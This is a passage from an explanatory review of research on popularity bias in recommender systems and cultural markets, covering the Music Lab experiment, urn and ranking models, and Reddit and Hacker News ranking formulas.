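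They also used the recommendations that people ignored. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that Ben likes a film. The system shows it to him in third place, where the simulation assumes a 50% chance that he looks at it, and he doesn't click. The probability that he likes it falls to 1 - 0.2/(1 - 0.5 × 0.8) = 67%. If he ignores it in third place again, the probability falls to 44%. This correction reduced popularity bias and increased clicks, because the system stopped showing popular items to people who had repeatedly ignored them.

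Holzleitner and colleagues tested two methods that reorder the recommendations after every retraining. One, xQuAD, recommends more items from outside the most popular group, which they define as the smallest set of items that accounts for 80% of choices. The other, Calibration, is designed to match the mix of popular and less popular items in each user's history. On the larger MovieLens dataset, both methods kept popularity bias lower through all 50 rounds, but only when they had a high weight in the ranking (0.6 or 0.8 out of 1). On Epinions, a much sparser dataset of product reviews, the effect was sometimes small even at these weights.

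One reason may be how much of the data the simulation creates. Users start with an average of 96 ratings on MovieLens and 35 on Epinions, and each adds 50. By the end, simulated choices make up about 34% of the MovieLens data and 59% of the Epinions data. This could be a particular problem for Calibration, because its target comes from the user's history and shifts toward popular items if recommendations fill that history with them.

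The lasting effect on MovieLens also depends on applying the method every time. Holzleitner and colleagues don't test what happens after they stop applying it, so their results show that the method can keep working, but not that it permanently changes what the model learns.

### Language models as simulated users

More recent simulations replace the simple choice rules with language models. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated shopper a memory of recent choices and a written profile, which was based on real Amazon purchases and updated periodically. In each of 15 rounds, a language model picked one of five recommended products for each shopper, and the recommender then retrained. The study simulated 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys.

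They compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes, which it produces one at a time. Similar items can share codes, so learning about one item can affect how the model recommends others.

The variety of product categories on each shopper's list usually shrank, though not always. The average Jaccard similarity between different shoppers' lists after 15 rounds was:

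| Recommender | Office products | Toys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 |

For lists of five, a score of 0.223 means that two shoppers shared nearly two products on average, while 0.064 means well under one. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to making lists alike. The office results support this, but on toys OneRec ended with the most similar lists of the four. Its similarity score had peaked at 0.103 in the fourth round and then partly fallen, so a shorter simulation would have made it look much worse.

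The language-model shoppers in this simulation can give reasons for their choices and develop new interests, but they have to choose one of the five recommended products in every round, with no option to decline or shop elsewhere. However realistic their reasons sound, the results still rest on the assumption that every new choice comes from the recommender.

*Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its feedback loop doesn't worsen popularity bias, and that less popular artists gained a larger share of recommendations over four rounds. But the loop is a conversation about a single recommendation. One language model suggests an artist, another accepts or explains why not, and both keep the exchange in memory. The underlying recommender never retrains on the outcome, and no user's choice affects what another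 user sees, so an artist who gains a listener in one conversation gets no advantage in the next.

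## The Music Lab experiment: eight parallel histories of the same songs

The simulations all rest on assumptions about how users react to what they see. The Music Lab experiment instead observed real people on a music site that was run with several separate histories. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

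### One menu, nine separate groups

Participants saw a menu with the names of the bands and songs. They clicked on a song to play it, rated it, and then decided whether to download it. They could try as many songs as they liked, but at least half tried no more than one.

The site assigned each newcomer at random to one of nine groups. Eight were "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu showed how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and nobody saw the counts from another world. The ninth group, the independent condition, had about 1,400 people and saw no counts.

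Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, with different participants. In the grid experiment, each person saw the songs in a random arrangement, so they could judge popularity only from the download counts. In the list experiment, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, which added position bias. The independent condition used random order both times.

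A song's share of downloads in the independent condition can serve as a measure of its quality. Participants in that condition chose from the same songs, in random order and without knowing what others had chosen, so no song had an advantage in exposure. Salganik and Watts (2009) call this share "appeal" rather than quality in their follow-up, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. The share does depend on the audience. When the list experiment was repeated on a smaller scale with 2,930 mostly older people, the Pearson correlation between the two audiences' shares in the independent condition was only 0.37. The measure is also noisy. In the grid experiment, the independent condition produced 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song, and a count of that size typically varies by about 6 through chance.

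### How unpredictability works

To measure between-run instability, Salganik and colleagues compare market shares. A song's market share is its downloads divided by all downloads in its world, and its unpredictability is the average difference in that share over all pairs of worlds. Here are two invented songs in three worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit: share (rank) | 14% (1st) | 8% (2nd) | 5% (4th) |
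| Middling song: share (rank) | 2.2% (14th) | 1.6% (22nd) | 1.1% (33rd) |

The hit's share differs by 6 percentage points between worlds 1 and 2, by 9 between worlds 1 and 3, and by 3 between worlds 2 and 3. Its unpredictability is the average of these differences, (6 + 9 + 3)/3 = 6 points, or 0.06. For the middling song, it is (0.6 + 1.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.73 points. With eight worlds, each song's average covers 28 pairs, and the unpredictability of the whole condition is the average over all 48 songs.

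The middling song varies more than the hit when measured by rank, moving nearly 13 places on average between two worlds while the hit moves two. Among the real songs, too, the best varied most in share and the middling ones varied most in rank. Salganik and colleagues attribute this difference to the inequality of success. Near the top, the gaps between songs are wide, so a song can lose much of its share and drop only a place or two. In the middle, many songs have almost the same count, so in a world with 1,000 downloads, 11 more would lift the invented middling song from 33rd to 14th. A quality threshold in popularity rankings may also contribute to the difference.

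Some variation would occur even without visible counts, because 700 people are a small sample. To measure it, Salganik and colleagues split the independent condition into two random halves, calculated the unpredictability between them, and averaged the results of 1,000 splits.

### Visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable

The unpredictability figures below come from a reanalysis of the data by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*:

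| | Grid experiment | List experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent condition | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Chance of trying the current most popular song, eight worlds | About 20% | Almost 50% |

The average song has a share of 1/48, or 2.1%. In the list experiment, a song's share differed between worlds by an average of 1.3 percentage points, more than half the average share. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.4 points of that difference.

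The evidence that the ordered list increased unpredictability is weaker than the evidence that it increased inequality. A rise in unpredictability this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two audiences also differed, as women made up 36% of participants in the grid experiment and 74% in the list experiment.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. So the songs had a fairly stable order of appeal, but the ranking in any single world reflected it only partly.

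Salganik and Watts also tried to predict the songs' shares in the list experiment. Guessing 1/48 for every song gave a total error of 0.77, and using the shares from the independent condition reduced it by only 16%, to 0.65. Some of the remaining error comes from the method rather than chance. Shares are more even in the independent condition, so the predictions would be wrong even if the songs finished exactly in order of quality but with wider gaps between them.

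Once a world was under way, its outcome became easier to predict. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) derived a rule that often identified the eventual winner early. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that early popularity predicted later popularity better than quality did in the list experiment, but not in the grid experiment.

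### Trying a song and downloading it

Krumme and colleagues divide each choice into two steps, trying a song and then deciding whether to download it. They conclude that counts and position affected which songs people tried, but not whether people downloaded a song after hearing it.

In their model, the chance of downloading a song after hearing it is fixed at its value in the independent condition. The chance of trying it is proportional to

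visibility of its position × (downloads so far + α × appeal of its title).

The titles' appeals add up to 1, and α sets how much they matter compared with the download counts. The best-fitting α was 900 for the grid and 200 for the list. By the end, a world had about 1,000 downloads, so counts mattered roughly as much as titles in the grid and five times as much in the list. For the list experiment, the model gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 0.012, close to the real values of 0.51 and 0.0127.

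The good fit shows that the results can be explained without counts affecting the second step, but it doesn't rule out such an effect. Krumme and colleagues also found that the appeal of a song's title was unrelated to how often people downloaded the song after hearing it. That comparison uses the independent condition, where nobody saw any counts, so it can't show whether counts affect the second step either.

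Overall download rates are more relevant. In the list experiment, 40.1% of listens led to a download in the eight worlds, compared with 37.7% in the independent condition. The gap was larger among the older participants, at 19.3% against 14.3%. Seeing download counts may have led these people to songs they liked more, or made them more willing to download whatever they heard. Comparing downloads of the same song at different counts would help distinguish between these explanations.

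If counts mainly guide what people try, they should matter less when people try more songs. The older participants tried about twice as many songs, and their two worlds were less unpredictable. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment by Antenore and colleagues that used only ten songs, few enough for everyone to try them all, and found no effect of social influence.

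### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) report a further experiment with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the chart in two worlds by swapping the download counts and positions of the most and least popular songs, the second and the 47th, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. The inversion also weakened the correlation between popularity and quality and reduced total downloads.

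Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reads the same data more optimistically. The inversion put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, the worse song's share of the pair's later downloads was smaller than the share the inversion had given it, and in most, the better song got more of those later downloads. Even the best song, which the inversion had moved to the bottom of the list, beat its rival among the second half of participants in both worlds, by 75 downloads to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other.

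Both accounts can be true. Suppose the inversion gives a worse song 50 downloads and a better one 5, and the next 60 downloads split 35 to 25 in the better song's favor. The worse song still leads by 75 to 40, but its share of the pair's total has fallen from 91% to 65%, and the better song will overtake it if the trend continues.

Van de Rijt found a similar correction in the original experiments, where nobody had tampered with the counts. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated each half's rank correlation with quality. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the grid experiment, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost equal to the 0.79 for a similar-sized sample of later downloads from the independent condition. The correction was less complete in the list experiment, where popularity also determined position. The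 average there rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the corresponding 0.75.

Even if songs eventually rank in order of quality, the size of each song's success may not reflect its quality. When Krumme and colleagues extended their list simulation from 2,500 listens to 100,000, unpredictability fell by only about 30%, from 0.012 to 0.0083. If it had come only from sampling noise, it would have fallen by about 84%. Van de Rijt doesn't dispute this kind of unpredictability. He claims only that better songs tend to end up ahead of worse ones.

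### Later versions with images and language models

Epstein and colleagues repeated the design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. In 16 worlds, 549 people cast 2,370 votes. Showing vote counts and displaying popular animals larger raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08 and unpredictability from about 0.016 to 0.026. The lists without counts also put popular animals first, so these increases reflect the effect of displaying popularity in addition to ordering by it. The estimates are rough because each world had only about 150 votes.

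In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) let 1,008 people make new items as well as choose them. Each participant picked a small black-and-white image, altered it and added the result to the collection. Showing how often others had picked each image raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 and made the images less varied. Separate judges also rated them less attractive and less creative for most of the experiment, though the difference shrank or reversed towards the end.

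Hashemi and colleagues replaced the listeners with agents run by 13 language models. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. All 13 models produced more unpredictable outcomes than people had when counts were visible and songs were in random order, and ten did when songs were ordered by count. The comparison is loose, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and every agent in a population ran on the same model. Still, simulations that use language models as shoppers may overstate how readily people follow a visible count.

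### From a shared chart to a recommender

*Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) calls Music Lab a "simplified recommender system". The description partly fits the list experiment, where past choices determined which songs people saw first and so affected what they chose next. But Music Lab had no trained model and no personalization. Everyone in a world saw the same songs with the same counts, and past choices influenced later ones only through those counts and, in the list experiment, the song order.

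The experiment shows that, with a real audience, chance differences among early users can change which songs in the same catalogue become hits. It can't show how large this effect would be in collaborative filtering, where personalization might weaken it by letting different songs succeed with different groups. Many recommenders also rank items without displaying counts, which Music Lab never tested. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that the outcome depends on how a site uses social influence, and that ranking songs by quality would make the outcome predictable.

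Music Lab's listeners could also reach every song by scrolling, whereas a recommender doesn't show most of its catalogue. Van de Rijt tested the effect of limited visibility in a new experiment, where participants chose between two options, A and B, in seven pairs. Option A was less popular among people who saw no counts, but it started with about 93% of the displayed choices. When everyone could see both options, B won a majority of the new choices in all seven pairs.

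In another condition, participants could choose only from what two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the system recorded A automatically. Let x be A's share of past choices and q the chance that someone offered both options picks A. The chance that the next recorded choice is A is then

x² + 2x(1 - x)q.

This is greater than x only if q is above one half. So A's share grows whenever more than half of the people with a real choice pick A, however large that share already is. When everyone can see both options, the chance is q, and A would need 93% of new choices to keep a 93% share.

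With this restriction, A drew more than half of the choices in two of the seven pairs, at 53.6% and 55.1%. Van de Rijt reports that A locked in as the winner in both. The condition had only about 550 participants, so the 53.6% is within sampling error of an even split.

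## When ranking by popularity puts the better item first

In van de Rijt's experiment, most new choices went to the better option rather than its falsely popular rival, as long as people could see both. A few simple models show how strongly popularity can influence choices before this correction fails. The first case has two items of equal quality, so there is nothing to correct.

### A lasting gap between equal items

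The Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the balls stand for past plays of two equally good songs, each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of past plays.

The first two draws are both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both black with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. Likewise, after 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the share of red balls settles down in every run, but at a random value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two colors stand for plays of two identical songs, one song ends up with more than 90% of the plays in one run out of five.

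The early draws mostly determine the final share of red. If the urn holds n balls and the share of red is x, the final share averages x, with a standard deviation of √(x(1 - x)/(n + 1)). After ten draws that include eight reds, the urn has nine red balls and three black ones, so the final share averages 75% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If red keeps the same share through another thousand draws, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points.

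Not every process in which popularity leads to more popularity has this kind of lock-in. Pemantle describes a closely related process that doesn't, Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the shares always return to one half eventually, though this can take a very long time. With those numbers, the number of draws must grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve the average distance from one half.

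The outcome also depends on how often people follow the majority. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes customers who each ask three earlier customers which of two products they bought. Each customer usually buys the product that most of the three bought, and otherwise buys the other one. If customers follow the majority less than five times in six, the two products end up with equal shares. If they follow it nine times in ten, one product ends up with about 85% of the market.

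### Two answers of known quality

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues looked for a similar threshold when one option is better in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020). They asked about 1,800 people, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, ten questions with correct answers, such as how many dots a picture contains. One group of 596 typed in their own guesses. A control group of 586 saw two randomly generated answers, one above the other, and picked the better one. A third group of 587 did the same, but the first answer was falsely labeled as the most popular, when the order was actually random.

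The control group chose the first answer 52% of the time, and the group with the label chose it 59% of the time.

Burghardt and colleagues used the typed guesses to measure the quality of each answer. They counted an answer as better the closer it was to the average guess, measuring distance on a logarithmic scale and in units of the guesses' standard deviation. They got similar results when they measured distance from the true value instead.

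As an invented example, suppose the average guess is 100 dots, one standard deviation is a factor of two, and users choose between the answers 100 and 150. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 122, and 61.5% of people would guess below it, closer to 100 than to 150. In the model of Burghardt and colleagues, this 61.5% is s, the probability that an unbiased user prefers the better answer.

Not everyone chooses this way, however. A fraction r of users choose at random. Of the rest, a fraction p take the first answer whatever it is. The better answer's share of the votes is then:

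- r/2 + (1 - r)(p + (1 - p)s) when it comes first
- r/2 + (1 - r)(1 - p)s when it comes second

The best fit was p = 0.05 and r = 0.28 for the control group, and p = 0.21 and r = 0.08 for the labeled group. Burghardt and colleagues say that about 20% of users chose for reasons other than quality, but that figure counts only votes for the first answer. If we include random votes for the second answer, the fitted model gives 32% for the control group and 27% for the labeled group.

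### The threshold

Now suppose a website puts the answer with more votes on top. The better answer is sure to lead eventually if it gets more than half of the votes even while it is second:

r/2 + (1 - r)(1 - p)s > 1/2.

Subtracting r/2 from both sides and dividing by (1 - r)(1 - p) gives

s > 1/(2(1 - p)).

The random voters cancel out because they split evenly between the answers. With p = 0.05, the threshold is 1/1.9 = 0.526, so almost any difference in quality is enough to guarantee the right order. With p = 0.2, it is 1/1.6 = 0.625. In the dots example, an answer of 100 would be sure to beat an answer of 156 or more, but not one of 150. If p is one half or higher, no difference in quality guarantees the right order.

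Below the threshold, whichever answer is on top gets most of the votes, so either order can become permanent. If the top answer gets a share u of the votes, and u is more than one half, the chance that it ever loses a lead of k votes is ((1 - u)/u)^k, by the gambler's ruin formula. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *Ranking with Popularity Bias* for two equally good items with position bias, where each order is equally likely to become permanent.

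Take p = 0.2 and r = 0.09, the values Burghardt and colleagues used in their simulations, and suppose s is 0.6. While the worse answer is on top, it gets 51.8% of the votes. It will eventually lose a one-vote lead with probability 93%, a ten-vote lead with probability 48%, and a 200-vote lead with a probability of less than one in a million. If the site orders tied answers at random, the long-run results are:

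| Unbiased users who prefer the better answer | Its share of votes when second | Chance the worse answer ends on top, from a tie | The same, if the worse answer starts ten votes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 42.4% | 42% | 97% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 10% | 56% |
| 70% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |

A ten-vote head start is realistic, because the worse answer may have been posted earlier. In simulations by Burghardt and colleagues, a slightly worse answer often still ranked first after 20,000 votes, even without a head start.

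Even above the threshold, recovery can be slow. At 70%, the better answer needs about 1,800 votes to make up a deficit of 200. At 63%, just above the threshold, it needs about 27,000, and few web pages ever get that many.

The threshold also depends on the task. When Burghardt and colleagues fitted the labelled questions separately, p was about 0.15 for comparing lengths and areas, which gives a threshold of 0.59, and about 0.36 for counting dots, which gives 0.78. People seem to rely more on the order when the question is hard, which is also when the crowd's help would be most useful.

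*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) proves a more general result for any number of items. If a higher rank brings an item more gains, the ranking eventually stops changing, but the final order can depend on luck. In one of the paper's examples, an item's chance of being the next choice is proportional to its own appeal plus a bonus for its rank. Suppose four items have appeals of 10, 6, 5 and 1, and each step up the ranking adds 2. Neighbours can get stuck in the wrong order only if their appeals differ by less than 2. The best and worst items therefore always end up first and last, while the middle two can end up in either order, much like Music Lab's middling songs.

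The number of similar items can also matter. *The few-get-richer* (2019) presents a model with two classes of items, in which a class can reach the top of a popularity ranking because it has few members.

### Ranking by inferred quality

In Burghardt and Lerman's simulated recommender, a good item could stay unpopular because nobody saw it. Here users see both answers, so their votes provide enough evidence to correct the order. Burghardt and colleagues propose an algorithm, RAICR, that uses the votes to estimate s and ranks the answer with the higher estimated quality first.

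Suppose an answer won 518 of the 1,000 votes cast while it was on top. Ranking by popularity would keep it there. But with p = 0.2 and r = 0.09, an answer only as good as its rival would have won about 591 votes from the top position. Solving the formula for s shows that only 40% of unbiased users would prefer the leading answer, so the algorithm moves its rival up.

To do this, a site has to record how many votes each answer got in each position, not just the totals. It also needs estimates of p and r, which could come from small experiments like this one. It doesn't need any information about the answers' content.

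The estimates needn't be exact. Assuming r = 0 when it was 0.09 made little difference in the simulations. An error in p matters more, but even a rough correction can help. If the true p is 0.3, ranking by popularity is only safe when s is above 0.714. Correcting for a p of 0.2 removes part of the bias and, by the same reasoning, lowers the threshold to 0.571. Overestimating p can do harm, because the algorithm then attributes some of a good answer's real lead to its position. When Burghardt and colleagues assumed a p of 0.2 but the true value was 0.1, their method did slightly worse than ranking by popularity after 20,000 votes, provided both answers had started level.

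They also tested ranking by recency, which puts the most recently chosen answer on top. No early lead can last under this rule, but it discards nearly all the evidence. In the example with s = 0.6, ranking by recency has the better answer on top only 59% of the time, however many votes come in, compared with 90% for ranking by popularity from a level start.

The experiment covered only pairs of answers, and the workers had no financial reason to choose well. But Burghardt and colleagues note that the effect of being listed first was similar to what earlier work had found on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They suggest that sites that can't model their users show new items in random order, or hide vote counts until there are enough votes.

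The online fashion shop Zalando has tried a related correction, which Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues describe in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*. They gave the ranking model each item's position during training, then used the same default position for every item when producing new rankings. In a live trial, the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, with no significant change in engagement or sales measures. In tests on past data, versions that attributed more to position reduced popularity further but also ranked relevant items less well, as we might expect from overestimating p. The study doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the items that moved up were better.

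### A case for some popularity bias

If people are poor judges of quality, the choices of others might help them. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) test this in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* with a simulated market where each item has a fixed quality drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Each step in the market is one choice of an item. With probability β, the chance of picking an item is proportional to 1/rank^α, where rank is the item's popularity rank. Otherwise, the chance is proportional to the item's quality. Nematzadeh and colleagues call α the cost of exploring. At α = 0, rank makes no difference. At α = 1, the tenth most popular item is a tenth as likely to be picked as the top one, and at α = 2 it is a hundredth as likely. They simulated the market 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with a million choices per run.

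With no popularity bias, the average quality of the chosen items is 2/3, and the Kendall correlation between popularity and quality is 1. When choices depend only on popularity, average quality is 1/2 and the correlation is 0, averaged over many runs. Between these extremes, average quality was highest at α = 1 and β of about 0.4. Popularity bias always lowered the correlation, but only slightly when β was small.

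Popularity can help here because choosing in proportion to quality only weakly favours better items. An item with a quality of 0.9 is chosen three times as often as one with a quality of 0.3. Suppose there are 100 items, with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the popularity ranking matches the quality ranking. At α = 1, choices based on popularity then have an average quality of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for choices based on quality.

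Some popularity bias improves the average choice in this model, but it doesn't ensure that the best item ranks first. At the best settings, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the top item among these 100 gets at least 7.7% of all choices even if its quality is zero, while a perfect item in second place gets 5.1%. So once a bad item has a clear lead, it keeps it. The improvement comes from further down the ranking, where neighbouring ranks differ less in exposure and quality has more influence on the order.

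Ranking mistakes at the top do more harm when α is higher. At α = 2, the top item gets 61% of the popularity-based choices. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the ranking then settled too early and that average quality varied more from run to run.

The Kendall correlation can be high even when popularity leads people to choose worse items on average. If the worst of the 100 items is on top and the other 99 are in perfect order, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, and the correlation is 0.96. Yet with α = 2 and β = 0.4, the average quality of what people choose is 0.55, compared with 0.67 if they ignored popularity.

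### Comparing several items before choosing

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, assume that users are much better judges of quality. Each user inspects K items and always picks the best. Popularity affects only which items the user inspects, again with probabilities proportional to 1/rank^α. They ask how large K has to be for the popularity ranking to match the quality ranking exactly in the long run, whatever happens early on.

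If users inspect items at random (α = 0), K = 2 is enough, because the best item wins every comparison it appears in and all items appear equally often.

Popularity bias can keep the best item, H, ranked below the second best, M. Suppose there are 100 items, α is 0.5, K is 2, M is the most popular item, and H is the second most popular. Out of 1,000 users, about 100 see M with a worse item and choose M, while about 70 see H with a worse item and choose H. Only about four see both and discover that H is better. M therefore gains more choices than H and stays first.

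For larger K, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of drawing the first- and second-ranked items on any one draw. In a simplified version where the same item can come up twice, H wins if it comes up at least once, which has probability 1 - (1 - p₂)^K. M wins if it comes up and H doesn't, which has probability (1 - p₂)^K - (1 - p₁ - p₂)^K. H escapes from second place when its probability is the larger of the two. Gaeta and colleagues show that checking this one swap is enough to find the smallest safe K, and their condition gives:

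| α | Smallest safe K, 100 items | Smallest safe K, 10,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 83 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

They call α between 0 and 1 (including 1) the harmful regime, because the K needed grows with the catalogue. An α above 1 is the benign regime, where a small, fixed K is enough for a catalogue of any size.

A mild popularity bias is worse than a strong one because a strong bias shows the leading items together to more users. With α = 2 and K = 2, about 350 of the 1,000 users see both H and M, compared with four under the mild bias. That still isn't quite enough to rank H first, but it will be if users inspect a few more items.

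Gaeta and colleagues report which final orders are possible. With ten items, α = 1 and K = 2, four orders can last. One is correct, two have a single pair of neighbours swapped, and one has the top three reversed, which makes the third-best item the bestseller. The paper doesn't give rank correlations, but we calculate these orders' Kendall correlations with quality as 1, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.87. In simulations, such wrong orders were about as common as the right one, even when all items started equal.

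The best setting in Nematzadeh and colleagues, α = 1, falls in the harmful regime, but the two papers use different criteria. Gaeta and colleagues require the whole order to be right, while Nematzadeh and colleagues maximize the average quality of what people choose, which can be high even when the wrong item is on top.

The benign regime also has a drawback. With 100 items, α = 2 and K = 5, the best item gets 99% of all choices once the order is right, while the second-best item may be almost as good and get almost none. This is a poor result for a site that wants popularity to reflect how much items differ in quality.

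Users who simply take the bestseller make the right order harder to guarantee. If they are at least half of all users, no K can guarantee it. Random inspection is especially vulnerable to them because it gives each of the best items only a small advantage over the next. With 100 items and K = 2, the second-best item can hold the top spot if just one user in 5,000 simply takes the bestseller. With K = 10, the threshold is about one in 110.

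All of this assumes that users agree on what is best. Gaeta and colleagues also tried two and three groups of users with unrelated tastes. Inspecting more items still reduced the number of possible final orders, but more slowly, and no single order could suit everyone. A personalized recommender could show each group a different order, but the model doesn't include one.

### When popularity is part of what users want

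Tennenholtz and colleagues judge a ranking by user welfare, which they usually define as the total quality of the items users select. In their model, an item's pull on a user is the sum of its quality, a popularity effect and a position effect. A user chooses an item with pull d with probability e^d / (1 + S), where S is the sum of e^pull over all items on the list and the 1 accounts for the option of choosing nothing.

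Suppose item A has a quality of 0.2, a popularity effect of 0.6 and a position effect of 0.2, for a total of 1. Item B has a quality of 0.6 and no other advantage. Users choose A 49% of the time and B 33% of the time, although B would benefit them more. When Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated ranking by popularity in this model, some runs happened to put good items on top, while others kept poor ones there.

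Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a recommender that knows about the popularity effect can't always subtract it, as RAICR does for position. They assume that an item's popularity effect grows with each selection until it reaches a ceiling. Suppose item 1 has a quality of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.8, while item 2 has a quality of -0.2 and a ceiling of 1.2. Once both reach their ceilings, each has a total pull of 1, and users who see either one on its own take it 73% of the time. Users would make the same choices if each item had the other's quality and ceiling, so from then on more data can't show which item is better. In at least one of the two cases, any recommender will keep showing the worse item a substantial share of the time, and the lost welfare grows in proportion to the number of users.

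An algorithm can separate the effects of quality and popularity if users differ enough in how they respond to each. It helps, for instance, if some users care little about popularity. Assuming enough variation of this kind and a known position effect, Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm whose total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the loss per user is about a tenth as large. The algorithm has to try lists it is unsure about. In simulations, a version that didn't explore did worse, and so did one that explored but ignored the popularity effect.

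Users may also have good reasons to follow popularity. Popularity can hint at quality when they can't judge an item in advance, such as a video they haven't watched. Or they may value popularity itself, because a film is more fun when friends have seen it too. For the second case, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest measuring welfare as quality plus c times the popularity effect. They expect a recommender that ignores popularity bias to do reasonably well here, because the popular items it ranks higher are worth more to users. It would still fall short of the best possible, since it can't measure how much of an item's appeal comes from quality.

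The value of c can change which item is better. Suppose one film has a quality of 0.5 and a popularity effect of 0.4, and another has 0.6 and 0.1. If c is 1, the first film is worth 0.9 and the second 0.7. If c is 0.2, they are worth 0.58 and 0.62. People choose the same way in both cases, because the model's choice rule doesn't contain c. A site therefore can't tell from choices alone whether people enjoy popular items more or are merely drawn to them. It would need other evidence, such as asking people afterwards.

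### How well users judge quality

The models disagree about popularity partly because they make such different assumptions about users. This table sets aside position and popularity and compares how often a user would pick the better of two items:

| Model | What users can tell about quality | How often they pick the better item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pólya urn | Nothing, as the items are equal | No better item to pick |
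| Burghardt and colleagues | Which answer is closer to their own guess | 62% if the worse answer is 0.6 standard deviations off |
| Nematzadeh and colleagues | Enough to choose in proportion to quality | 60% for qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Tennenholtz and colleagues | A noisy impression of each item | 57% for qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Gaeta and colleagues | Exactly which inspected item is best | 100% |

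The 62% is the only figure that comes from a model fitted to people's choices, and it applies to questions about dots and shapes. Songs or films could be easier or harder to judge.

In a large catalogue with evenly spread qualities, choosing items in proportion to their quality gives the same results as picking two at random and taking the better one. Without popularity bias, the model of Nematzadeh and colleagues is therefore equivalent to that of Gaeta and colleagues with K = 2. The benign regime depends on users who compare more than two items and never make a mistake.

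With two items, Gaeta and colleagues find that popularity becomes unreliable once half of all users simply take the bestseller. The threshold of Burghardt and colleagues, 1/(2(1 - p)), gives the same limit when the remaining users always pick the better item, since it reaches 1 when p, the share of users who take the bestseller, is one half. If the remaining users pick the better item only 62.5% of the time, the limit drops to a fifth of all users.

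## Reddit and Hacker News: how closely votes follow quality

Reddit and Hacker News are websites where users submit links and vote on them. In the main studies here, both sites ranked links mostly by votes and age, without collaborative filtering, and everyone who opened the same list saw the same order. These rankings can't show what happens when a model learns from its own recommendations, but they do have a feedback loop, since votes give a link more exposure, which brings it more votes. Exposure is also unusually easy to estimate on these sites, because an outsider can record each link's position and how many votes it gained there.

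Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives both ranking formulas. Within each of Reddit's topic communities, or subreddits, the site ranked posts by

log(upvotes - downvotes) - age/750,

with age in minutes. If the logarithm is to base 10, a post needs ten times the net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older. Hacker News, which covers technology and has no downvotes on stories, ranked them by

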